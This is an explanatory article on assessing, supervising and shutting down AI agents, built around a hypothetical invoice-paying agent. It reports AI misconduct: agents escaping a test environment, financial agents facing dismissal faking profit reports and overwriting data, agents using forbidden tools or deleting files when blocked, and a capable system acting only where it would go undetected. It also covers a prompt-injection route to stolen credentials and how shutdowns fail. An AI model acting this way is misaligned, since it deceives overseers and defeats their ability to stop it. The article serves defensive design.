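# Risk assessment, monitoring and emergency shutdown of AI agents

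## What do risk assessment, supervision and emergency shutdown mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and carries out a task in several steps by using tools, with limited human involvement. The tools are ordinary software, such as an email account, a database or a company's payment system. Through them, an agent's mistakes have effects outside the agent, and switching it off does not undo those effects. To limit the damage, organisations that run agents assess the risks before an agent goes into use, supervise it while it runs, and keep a means of stopping it when something goes wrong.

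An AI agent works in a loop, in which the result of each step shapes the next, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for another. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may take the unscripted step of pausing to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

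Definitions of an agent differ in detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously. This definition suits a discussion of shutdown because stopping an agent cannot reverse the lasting changes it has already made outside the system.

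### The model and the program around it

An AI model only produces output. In an agent, some of that output is a request to use a tool, and a separate program reads the request and carries it out. Engineers call this program the harness, or the scaffolding. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the harness includes the loop that keeps the agent going, the tools, the guardrails and the handling of what the model gets to read.

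A hypothetical agent pays a company's invoices. The program sends the model the text of an invoice, a list of the available tools and the format for requesting each one. The model outputs a structured request, for instance to pay $2,000 to a certain account. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The program checks the request and, if it passes, instructs the bank using a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets an agent use an account or service. The program then adds the bank's reply to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which outputs its next request or a final answer.

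Because only the program can send a payment, a person can stop payments by halting the program or having the bank cancel the credential, whatever the model produces next. Telling the model to stop in a typed message is much less reliable, because the message is only more input and the model may respond with another request to pay. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* likewise argues that telling an agent to stop is of little use if it can keep using its tools. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's design principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of the principles.

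Engineers have to build the separation, and they can build it badly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which the company runs agents for its customers. In the first version, the code that the model wrote ran in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) as the credentials. An attacker could hide instructions in material that the agent would read (prompt injection), and those instructions only had to get the model to look around its own environment. With the stolen credentials, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions, which would have kept running even if the original program was halted. Anthropic's engineers then moved the credentials out of reach. For custom tools, the credentials are now stored in a vault, and an intermediary program fetches them and makes the call, so even the harness never has them. "The program around the model" therefore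 means several pieces of software, and whoever plans a shutdown has to know which of them has the credentials.

Where a shutdown must act also depends on how the system recovers from crashes and where its tools run. If the harness fails in Anthropic's service, a new copy can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. This protects long tasks, but it also means that killing one process may not end the agent's work. Some tools also run on the model provider's computers. When a customer's agent searches the web with Anthropic's own search tool, a single request can set off several searches in a loop that Anthropic controls and the customer's program takes no part in. All of this assumes that the agent acts only through its program. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke out of the environment meant to confine them.

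### Assessment before use, supervision during use, a stop when needed

A pre-deployment risk assessment examines, before an agent goes into use, what it could do wrong with the access it will have and which controls it needs. The assessment has to cover where the agent runs as well as the model because, as Anthropic observes, the same agent can reach different data and involves different stakes on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also begins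 with risk assessment. Its first heading covers assessing and bounding the risks upfront by choosing suitable uses and limiting what the agent may do.

Monitoring is the continuous recording and checking of a running agent's actions by rules, other models or people. Supervision is monitoring combined with the human authority to approve, correct or stop those actions. For example, if an accounts clerk can see a suspicious payment but has to wait until Monday for someone with the right to suspend the agent, the clerk is monitoring the agent without anyone supervising it.

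A trigger activates the third control, emergency shutdown. The trigger is the evidence or threshold that warrants a stop, and it depends on the other two controls, because someone must have decided beforehand which events are serious enough, and someone or something must be watching for them.

The controls run in order from assessment through supervision to shutdown, but they will soon be out of date if an organisation goes through them only once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an invented procurement agent. Its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate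 because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity.

Organisations should also reassess the risk after they stop an agent. NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices on this in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes. They also want operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before any agent restarts.

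### Emergency stop and planned shutdown

An emergency stop, popularly called a kill switch, is an immediate halt that overrides the agent's task. A planned shutdown is a designed and rehearsed sequence of steps that brings an agent and its unfinished work to a safe state, meaning that the agent can do no further harm and its absence causes no harm.

The distinction comes from machinery, where the red button stops the machine as fast as possible, even if this damages it, while an ordinary shutdown turns the parts off in order. Engineering standards sort stops into similar categories. For the invoice agent, an emergency stop might mean cutting its access to the bank in the middle of a payment run. No more money leaves, which meets the first half of the definition of a safe state. The second half may not be met, because some suppliers are still waiting for their money and the bank may have executed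 a payment that the company's books do not show. A planned shutdown deals with these problems too, but it takes longer, and a faulty agent that keeps working during the early steps can cause further losses.

Legislators have tended to treat the two as the same. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state, or who may stop the system and when. He distinguishes the switch, a technical artifact, from stopping, a legal and institutional practice. His point also applies to the invoice agent, since a button that halts payments is easy to provide but does not settle whether the night-shift clerk may press it.

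### Degrees of autonomy

How much these controls must do depends on how independently the agent acts. Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role. The table lists the five levels, with an added example about paying invoices.

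| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene | Paying invoices at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Directs the work throughout | The agent drafts a payment; a clerk checks and sends it |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan, takes over at any time | The agent and the clerk divide the invoices between them |
| Consultant | Leads the work and seeks advice | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes | The agent draws up a payment schedule and revises it on the clerk's advice |
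| Approver | Works alone except at obstacles and consequential actions | Approves or rejects, supplies missing information | The agent pays known suppliers and asks before it pays a new one |
| Observer | Plans and acts alone throughout | Reads the logs, uses an emergency stop | The agent pays everything; the clerk can only shut it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions available to an agent. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unattended all day, so it has high autonomy but can do little harm. A risk assessment must consider both, because the actions available to an agent determine what a fault can damage, and its autonomy determines how long the fault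 may continue before a person notices it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, which sorts agents by their authority to act. At the lowest level, an agent may only observe. At successive levels it may also propose actions, act after approval, act alone within set limits, and delegate some of its authority to other agents. This scale is easier to implement in software because a program can enforce a rule that no payment leaves without approval, whereas a role such as "consultant" describes a working relationship.

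Real agents seldom operate at a single level of autonomy. Anthropic lets users of some of its products choose, for each action, whether the agent may always take it, needs approval or may not take it at all. An agent can then read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. The company also reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests when a task takes dozens of steps, and it lets them approve a whole plan at the start instead. An agent's nominal level can therefore overstate how much a person is involved, since a user who approves every request is in effect only an observer. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn revenue alone and one that needs a simple approval to do so pose similar risks.

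### The invoice agent

The hypothetical agent that pays invoices is close to the observer end of the scale. It works day and night without asking for approval, and an employee checks on it occasionally and can override it. It makes 60 payments an hour, averaging $2,000 each, for a total of $120,000 an hour or $2.88 million a day. The company can recall a payment for 30 minutes after the agent sends it, so at any moment it can recall only about the last 30 payments, worth about $60,000.

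When the agent is faulty, it misdirects 5% of its payments. That is an average of three out of 60 an hour, and a loss of $6,000 an hour before any recall. Because the other 57 are correct, a clerk who checks a handful of recent payments will probably find nothing wrong. Halting the agent also halts the correct payments. The company's exposure is the loss that builds up from the start of the fault until the stop takes effect.

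The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the job is plausible. In its report on the Singapore framework, Computer Weekly includes processing payments without direct human intervention among the things agents can do. But the company has gone further than the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. A single $2,000 payment might count as low-risk in a large firm, but it is harder to say that of an agent that can use the company's bank account unsupervised through the night.

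## Why is an emergency stop not enough on its own?

An emergency stop does nothing about a fault until someone uses it, and it doesn't detect faults. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga compared a new kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it". A company therefore also needs risk assessment to limit the damage a fault can do, and monitoring so that staff know when to use the stop. They can then end any fault that gets past the limits.

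Often there is no single stop button either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents need.

### What a fault costs

A short formula shows how much each control contributes:

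unrecovered loss = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop − recall window)

The times to detect, decide and stop add up to the period from the start of the fault until the stop takes effect. Multiplying this total by the loss rate gives the company's exposure. The recall window is subtracted from the total because the company can still call back whatever the agent sent within that window before it stopped. If the whole episode is shorter than the window, the company recovers everything, so the result is set to zero rather than a negative number.

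The faulty invoice agent misdirects $6,000 an hour. Suppose a clerk who notices the fault needs 25 minutes to reach a manager and get a decision, and cutting the agent off from the bank takes another 5. If the fault begins at 10 p.m. and nobody notices until 8 a.m., the agent runs for ten and a half hours and misdirects $63,000. If an automatic check finds the fault after 90 minutes, the agent runs for two hours and misdirects $12,000. The table also shows the effect of recalls, an instant stop and a cap on payments.

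| Case | Fault to stop | Loss before recalls | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found after 10 hours | 10 h 30 min | $63,000 | $60,000 |
| Found after 90 minutes | 2 h | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Found after 90 minutes, instant stop | 1 h 55 min | $11,500 | $8,500 |
| Found after 90 minutes, payment cap | 2 h | $6,000 | $4,500 |

Finding the fault sooner saves $51,000. Replacing the five-minute stop with an instant one saves only $500 more, however long the fault has been running. In this example, deciding and stopping take 30 minutes, which happens to equal the recall window. The two cancel out, so the unrecovered loss depends only on the loss rate and on how long the fault goes unnoticed.

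The cap in the last row limits the agent to $60,000 of payments an hour, half its normal volume. That halves the loss rate and cuts the unrecovered loss from $9,000 to $4,500, even though nobody detects the fault or stops the agent any faster. However, half the invoices must now wait or go to a clerk. A narrower limit, such as requiring approval for any account missing from the supplier list, might catch more bad payments and delay fewer good ones.

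The formula also assumes that recalls work immediately. An opinion article in Gulf News notes that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, so the business has to check whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. If that check takes ten minutes after the halt, another ten minutes' worth of payments can no longer be recalled and the loss rises by $1,000, twice what the instant stop saves. But a clerk allowed to recall payments as soon as the fault is discovered could reduce the $9,000 loss to $6,000, because everything the agent sent while the manager was deciding could still be recalled.

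Taking 25 minutes to decide is not unusually slow. Gulf News also describes an OpenAI rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule is useful because indecision leads to a pause. Many companies have no such default. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, while 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it. A company that only logs the action has no limit on how long a decision can take. Detection is also hard, because an agent that pays a vendor twice uses a genuine login, and security tools register an authorised user doing authorised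 work.

Specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend that companies running agents track a related measure called "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. This measure starts when the weakness appears, whereas exposure starts with the first loss. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) points out that the unit is minutes although agents act in milliseconds. The invoice example has the same weakness, because it assumes a steady loss of $100 a minute, while an attacker who took over the agent would probably try to send as much as possible at once. A cap would still limit the loss, but a person watching a screen might see the transfer only after it had happened.

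### Failures that a faster stop cannot fix

Perez describes six scenarios in which an emergency stop fails. In one, people have a working stop but do not use it, which is a problem of authority and judgement. The other five are a more serious problem for a kill switch, because even someone ready to use it could not rely on it. Perez based the scenarios on the research literature and documented incidents. They illustrate how stops fail, but Perez does not estimate how often this happens.

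In the scenario closest to the invoice agent, a financial agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Reversing a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete. In the formula, nearly all the loss falls in the first seconds and the recall window is close to zero, so a better alarm or stop button would not help much. A limit on how much the agent may sell without approval would help, but someone has to set it before the agent starts.

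Sometimes the person who notices the danger has no way to stop the agent. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no account and does not understand the system. The child notices almost immediately, but the time to stop could be as long as it takes an adult to come home. The oven has no equivalent of the red button on an escalator, which any bystander can press. A manufacturer could fit one, but only if somebody considered during the risk assessment who would be in the room.

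Other losses continue after a successful halt. In Perez's example, an agent that controls a country's energy allocation diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Operators stop the agent, but the plants need days to recover and the population has no other supply. Perez notes that a cyanobacteria bloom, not AI, did shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. The formula badly understates such losses because it includes only those that occur before the agent stops. The suppliers left unpaid when the invoice agent halts are a milder example. A fallback prepared in advance, such as stored water or a clerk who can pay urgent invoices by hand, limits the damage in these cases.

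People also need evidence to know when to use a stop, and that evidence may be missing or false. In Perez's gravest scenario, a system gets around the safeguards on a powerful model's dual-use abilities, which serve both legitimate research and weapons, and causes a catastrophe. He argues that evidence may become scarcer as the stakes rise, because a more capable system is better at predicting which of its actions people would detect and may take only those they would miss. A long period without incidents would then be weak evidence of safety. He also cites an experiment in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data. He concedes that such experiments use stylised dilemmas and that nobody knows how often agents do this in real use. Still, in ordinary cases it takes little effort to check an agent against records it can't edit, as when a company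 compares its invoice agent's ledger with the bank's statements.

In the last of the five, an ordinary assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. The invoice agent might first correct an obvious typing error in an account number, then accept a change of account that a supplier sends by email, and eventually add a new supplier because an invoice looks genuine. No single step would justify a stop, so a trigger tied to single actions never fires. Perez is more hopeful about this failure. He cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. One study is limited evidence, and a warning three steps ahead helps little if the agent takes those steps in a second and nothing stops it automatically.

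Perez concludes that, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation has to start earlier, with permissions and gates that restrict what the system can do before any stop is needed. Process plants likewise use several layers of protection, each covering failures the others may miss. In Perez's five scenarios, the control that would have helped most usually had to be in place beforehand.

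### Halting an agent or redirecting it

Almost everyone in the industry's argument over kill switches wants to have one, but they disagree about how often anyone should have to use it.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, considers an emergency stop a last resort. In a November 2026 blog post, quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*, he compares it to a car's emergency brake, which no driver relies on as the main protection. He wants an agent to have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often fewer. He also asks developers to stress-test their controls and to monitor their models continuously.

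The payment cap saved the invoice company nine times as much as the instant stop, which gives Garman's argument some support. But engineers can only set limits against faults they have thought of. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) quotes Garman as writing that models push towards their objective and go through any gap in their boundaries, as water finds a crack in a foundation. If he is right, some agent will eventually find a gap that the stress tests missed.

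LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that changes by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, triggered AWS outages after engineers let it work with minimal oversight. The report supports Garman's case for narrow permissions, but it also suggests that a company can fail to apply this principle even when it has every reason to know it. AWS also has a commercial interest in the principle. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that Garman used the company's annual conference, shortly after the post, to present new products for identifying, limiting and observing agents.

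The security company Check Point recommends that software stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because people cannot react in time, the Finnish outlet ETN reports. Far more often, in Check Point's view, an agent pursues its task too persistently, and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files when it meets an obstacle. Halting the agent in such cases also abandons useful work, such as a half-finished software migration. Check Point instead proposes a control that compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe way to continue.

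Check Point tested this by comparing agents that were offered a safe alternative, agents whose dangerous actions were simply blocked, and agents with no protection. Offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as unprotected ones. The result is promising but hard to assess, because ETN gives no figures and notes that the experiment took place in a research setting and did not measure a commercial product. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI Defense Plane, which controls agents while they run (Help Net Security, *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane to govern and secure enterprise AI*, 2026).

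Academic work also suggests that guiding an agent can work better than ending its task. In *Environment Steering* (2026), Summers, Raghunath and colleagues tracked how data moved through an agent's work and checked each movement against written policies. When the agent broke a policy, it received feedback specific to that policy and situation. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes attacks on the agent, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. *ToolSafe* (2026), which also guides agents, reports that performance on harmless tasks held steady or improved by about 10%.

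Redirecting the agent was less effective in *RAIL Guard* (2026), which ran 1,600 trials under each condition. Checks on the agent's actions reduced the rate of unsafe ones from 10.6% to 7.1% at best, so about two-thirds of them still went through. Task completion barely changed, from 70.2% without the checks to 71.3% with checks and suggested corrections. In 31 attempts to revise a plan after a warning, no agent switched to a different unsafe action. If the invoice company achieved the same reduction, its $9,000 loss would fall to about $6,000, and it would still have to find the fault and stop the agent.

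That remainder is the case for a hard stop. CrowdStrike, another security company, launched one in November 2026, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, compares it to airbags, which even a well-designed car needs. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* explains that an administrator triggers the switch, and the software then halts the agent, keeps it from relaunching and bars it from the company's network. Straiker, which sells a rival switch, adds that blocking one dangerous action leaves the agent running and still vulnerable. This matters most with a hijacked agent, because the attacker can try again. Like Check Point, both companies have a commercial interest in the argument they make. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents* quotes Kurtz calling safe agents a "massive market opportunity".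 And because a person has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch, the switch shortens only the last and smallest delay in the invoice example. Any larger time saving would have to come from the monitoring platform that CrowdStrike sells with it.

The positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Check Point also wants a kill switch, and *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a research paper on redirecting, instructs the agent to revise actions it can make safe and refuse the rest. The remaining dispute is whether software can tell an over-eager agent from a hijacked one. Zenity, a vendor that favours redirecting, acknowledges in *a safer future with ai agents* that attackers and defenders can take the same actions with different intent.

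The invoice agent faces this problem. When it tries to pay an unfamiliar account, it may have misread a digit, or a fraudster may have hidden instructions in the invoice. Without knowing which happened, the company can hold that payment and direct the agent to the account in the company's records, while other payments continue. If the agent then tries to pay a second unfamiliar account, a simple misreading becomes less likely, and halting the agent is worth the interruption. Redirecting works this way only while the company can hold a payment before it is sent. Once money is going out to accounts that nobody can explain, the company should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

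## What should be assessed before an agent is deployed?

Organisations choose safeguards for an agent during the pre-deployment risk assessment, because safeguards such as payment controls must be set up in advance. A cap on payments limits a loss only if it is in force before the fault begins, and a clerk needs a built-in way to hold a suspicious payment. Organisations examine the task, the agent's autonomy and access, which of its actions people could reverse, who will depend on it and how an attacker might misuse it. They then test the agent and decide whether to deploy it, restrict it or reject it.

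The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published detailed joint guidance on what to assess before deploying an agent on 1 May 2026. One of the partners, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published its own interim advice on 20 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC acted after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, and it is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

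The joint guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NCSC's August advice, which is mainly for organisations that want to give agents significant autonomy, instead asks them to decide how much risk they will accept and to choose controls accordingly. The invoice company has gone further than the joint guidance recommends, but it could still follow the August advice.

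Two other frameworks cover more than cyber security. Singapore's framework for agentic AI begins with bounding the risks and also has sections on human accountability, technical controls and the responsibility of end users. The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, written by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to agents.

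### The task and the autonomy it needs

Some tasks don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. Much of invoice payment follows fixed rules, such as matching the amount to a purchase order and paying on the due date. A conventional program can apply those rules the same way every time, whereas an agent may act differently on identical prompts. An agent is more useful for reading invoices in unfamiliar formats, so a company could use one for that and leave the payments to a conventional program. The agent would then never need access to the bank.

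How easily someone can check the work also matters. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that agents do well in software engineering because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result. Paying invoices involves both kinds of work. Software can immediately check whether an amount matches an order, but someone may have to phone a supplier to check whether it has changed its bank.

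Once a company has chosen an agent, it has to decide how independent the agent should be. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's three levels of human oversight. People may approve actions before they happen ("human in the loop"), watch the agent and intervene if necessary ("on the loop"), or leave it to run without review ("out of the loop"). The invoice agent is nominally on the loop, but it runs without review between the employee's occasional checks, so the assessment should treat it as out of the loop.

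The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that misreads an account number may not detect anything unusual about the payment, and so may not request approval.

### Tools, data and credentials

The NCSC uses the term "blast radius" for what an agent could damage if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. Every credential the agent can reach adds to the blast radius, including sessions that are already logged in. An assessor therefore needs a list of what the agent can do with its credentials, which may be much more than its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs to see those of the person asking.

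The invoice agent has to read invoices, consult the supplier list and send payments. It does not need to edit the supplier list and should not be able to, because a rule that it may pay only listed suppliers gives no protection if it can add a supplier to the list. For similar reasons, the agencies want organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs that record their actions.

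The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from human users' identities. The company can then tell from its records which actions the agent took, and cancel the agent's access without locking out an employee. Credentials should expire as soon as is practical. An intermediary program can add them to requests so that the agent never sees them, as in Anthropic's service.

The timing of permission checks also matters. In one hypothetical scenario in the joint guidance, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial approval. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can use the old permission to reach account-management functions, and then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking the permission again before each sensitive request would have given the company a chance to refuse.

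Isolating an agent limits the remaining risk. Turner reports that the NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no external network access and uses a model hosted by the organisation itself. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware separated from everything else. The NCSC wants several layers of isolation because an agent might find and exploit a weakness in any one of them.

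The invoice agent can't operate at the highest level of network isolation because it has to reach the bank. The company can block all connections by default, allow the few that the agent needs and require a person to approve any other. These restrictions make it harder for a hijacked agent to send company data to a stranger. They don't stop a payment to the wrong account, because the agent sends that instruction over the permitted connection to the bank, so the company needs a separate control that examines the payment.

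### Reversible actions and people who depend on the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to rate actions partly by how reversible they are. They name system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network as actions that should need human approval. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Actions are often reversible only for a limited time. Once the 30-minute recall window for a payment closes, the company depends on the recipient's goodwill to get the money back. Actions can also be harder to undo in combination. Changing a supplier's account number is easy to undo, but if the agent then pays the new account and the recall window closes, correcting the number won't bring the money back. An assessor who rates the two actions separately may call the first one harmless.

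A related NCSC framework helps security teams estimate the risk of automating a defensive action. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person and leave the system unchanged. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that more research is needed into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. Until then, a rating is an informed judgement, and the company should revise it when something unexpected happens.

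The assessment also has to cover what happens when the agent stops running. Suppliers depend on the invoice agent for their money, and the company's cash forecast may depend on its records. A 24-hour halt would leave 1,440 invoices unpaid. A clerk who can pay 15 an hour by hand would get through only 120 in an eight-hour shift, so someone has to identify the urgent suppliers beforehand.

Other software may depend on the agent's output in less obvious ways. The joint guidance describes a group of agents that keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others use as if they were true. An assessor who lists every system that reads the agent's output at least knows which ones to check after a fault.

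### Misuse and manipulation

Security specialists use threat modelling to work out who might attack a system and how. For agents, the NCSC wants this to cover the instructions, tools, networks and every service the agent can reach directly or indirectly. It also wants organisations to write down "red lines" the agent must not cross.

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent just by asking it to do something. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives an agent broad access to its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't allowed to delete them. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions uses to act on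 their behalf.

The invoice agent is vulnerable to the same trick. A fraudster without access to the company's bank account can still email an invoice, which the agent will read. The threat model should therefore treat every incoming invoice as a possible attack.

Agents can also cause harm with no attacker involved. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to clear a backlog of invoices might pay ones the company disputes, because that is the fastest way to clear them.

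Better instructions help somewhat, but the NCSC warns against relying on them alone. During a long task, software may compress earlier text to make room for new material, and an important instruction can disappear. The company can repeat in the prompt its rule against paying unlisted accounts, but it should also put the rule in the payment program, which will block the payment even if the model has lost the instruction.

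### Deriving requirements from possible losses

A list of threats leaves out any that the people writing it didn't think of. Hazard analysis is more systematic because it starts with the losses an organisation cannot accept and works back to the conditions that could lead to them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for AI agents.

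Many older methods look for a part that breaks, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose a clerk receives a convincing email and adds a fraudulent account to the supplier list. The agent requests a payment to that account, the payment program confirms that the account is on the list, and the bank follows a valid instruction to send the money to the fraudster.

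Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents. One chain in their analysis runs as follows:

1. **Loss:** People lose control over the company's internal infrastructure or code.
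2. **Hazard:** The safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use.
3. **Constraint:** The safeguards and oversight must match or exceed those capabilities and that autonomy at all times.

The analysts get from the second step to the third by restating each hazard as a requirement to prevent it. They then add "if-then" constraints for what should happen if the system enters the hazardous state anyway. The words "at all times" mean that the company has to reassess its safeguards whenever it changes the model, because a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may be too weak for its replacement. A one-off test of a single model would not produce that requirement.

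For the invoice agent, the loss is money that the company cannot recover. One hazard is that the agent can pay an unverified account. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that no payment may be sent to an unverified account. The if-then constraint is that if one is sent, the company must find and recall it within 30 minutes.

The company can't currently meet that last constraint, because deciding to stop the agent and then stopping it use up the whole recall window. If monitoring software could cut the agent off without waiting for the manager, the company would have 25 minutes to detect the fault.

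STPA then examines how each control action, such as cancelling the agent's bank credential, could itself contribute to a loss. The clerk might fail to cancel the credential during a fault, cancel it during a normal payment run, or cancel it after the recall window has closed. The clerk might also restore the credential before anyone has found the cause of the fault. Each error needs a different remedy, such as a clearer alarm or a rule about who may restart the agent.

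Carlucci and colleagues studied published safety frameworks and regulations. They found a named authority for expanding an AI system's deployment but none for reducing it, and no indication of who would exercise the power to pause or restrict the system. They also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough, given how fast agents act. They acknowledge that companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it.

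Carlucci and colleagues note that other analysts applying the method to the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards. They also rejected numerical estimates for loss of control, partly because there has been no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate. The invoice company, by contrast, can count its bad payments and see whether a new limit reduces them.

### The invoice agent's assessment

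The table shows a short assessment of the invoice agent. It pairs each hazard with a limit that applies from the first day, a signal for the people or software monitoring the agent, and a way to stop the harm.

| Hazard | Reversibility | Limit | Monitoring signal | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an unverified account | Recall within 30 minutes | The payment program holds payments to unlisted accounts | A second held payment within an hour | Cancel the bank credential and recall recent payments |
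| It pays the same invoice twice | Recall within 30 minutes; later, ask the supplier for a refund | The payment program rejects repeated invoice numbers | Two matching payments on the bank statement | Suspend payments to that supplier and check the others |
| It changes a supplier's account details | Easy to undo until the next payment | The agent can read the supplier list but not edit it | Any edit under the agent's identity | Cancel access to the list and hold all payments |
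| It sends a burst of payments | Recall within 30 minutes, if staff can keep up | A cap of $180,000 an hour | Attempts to exceed the cap | The payment program halts the agent automatically |
| It stops while invoices are due | The company can pay later, perhaps with a fee | A clerk keeps a list of urgent suppliers | No payments for 15 minutes during a run | Keep the agent off while the clerk pays urgent invoices by hand |

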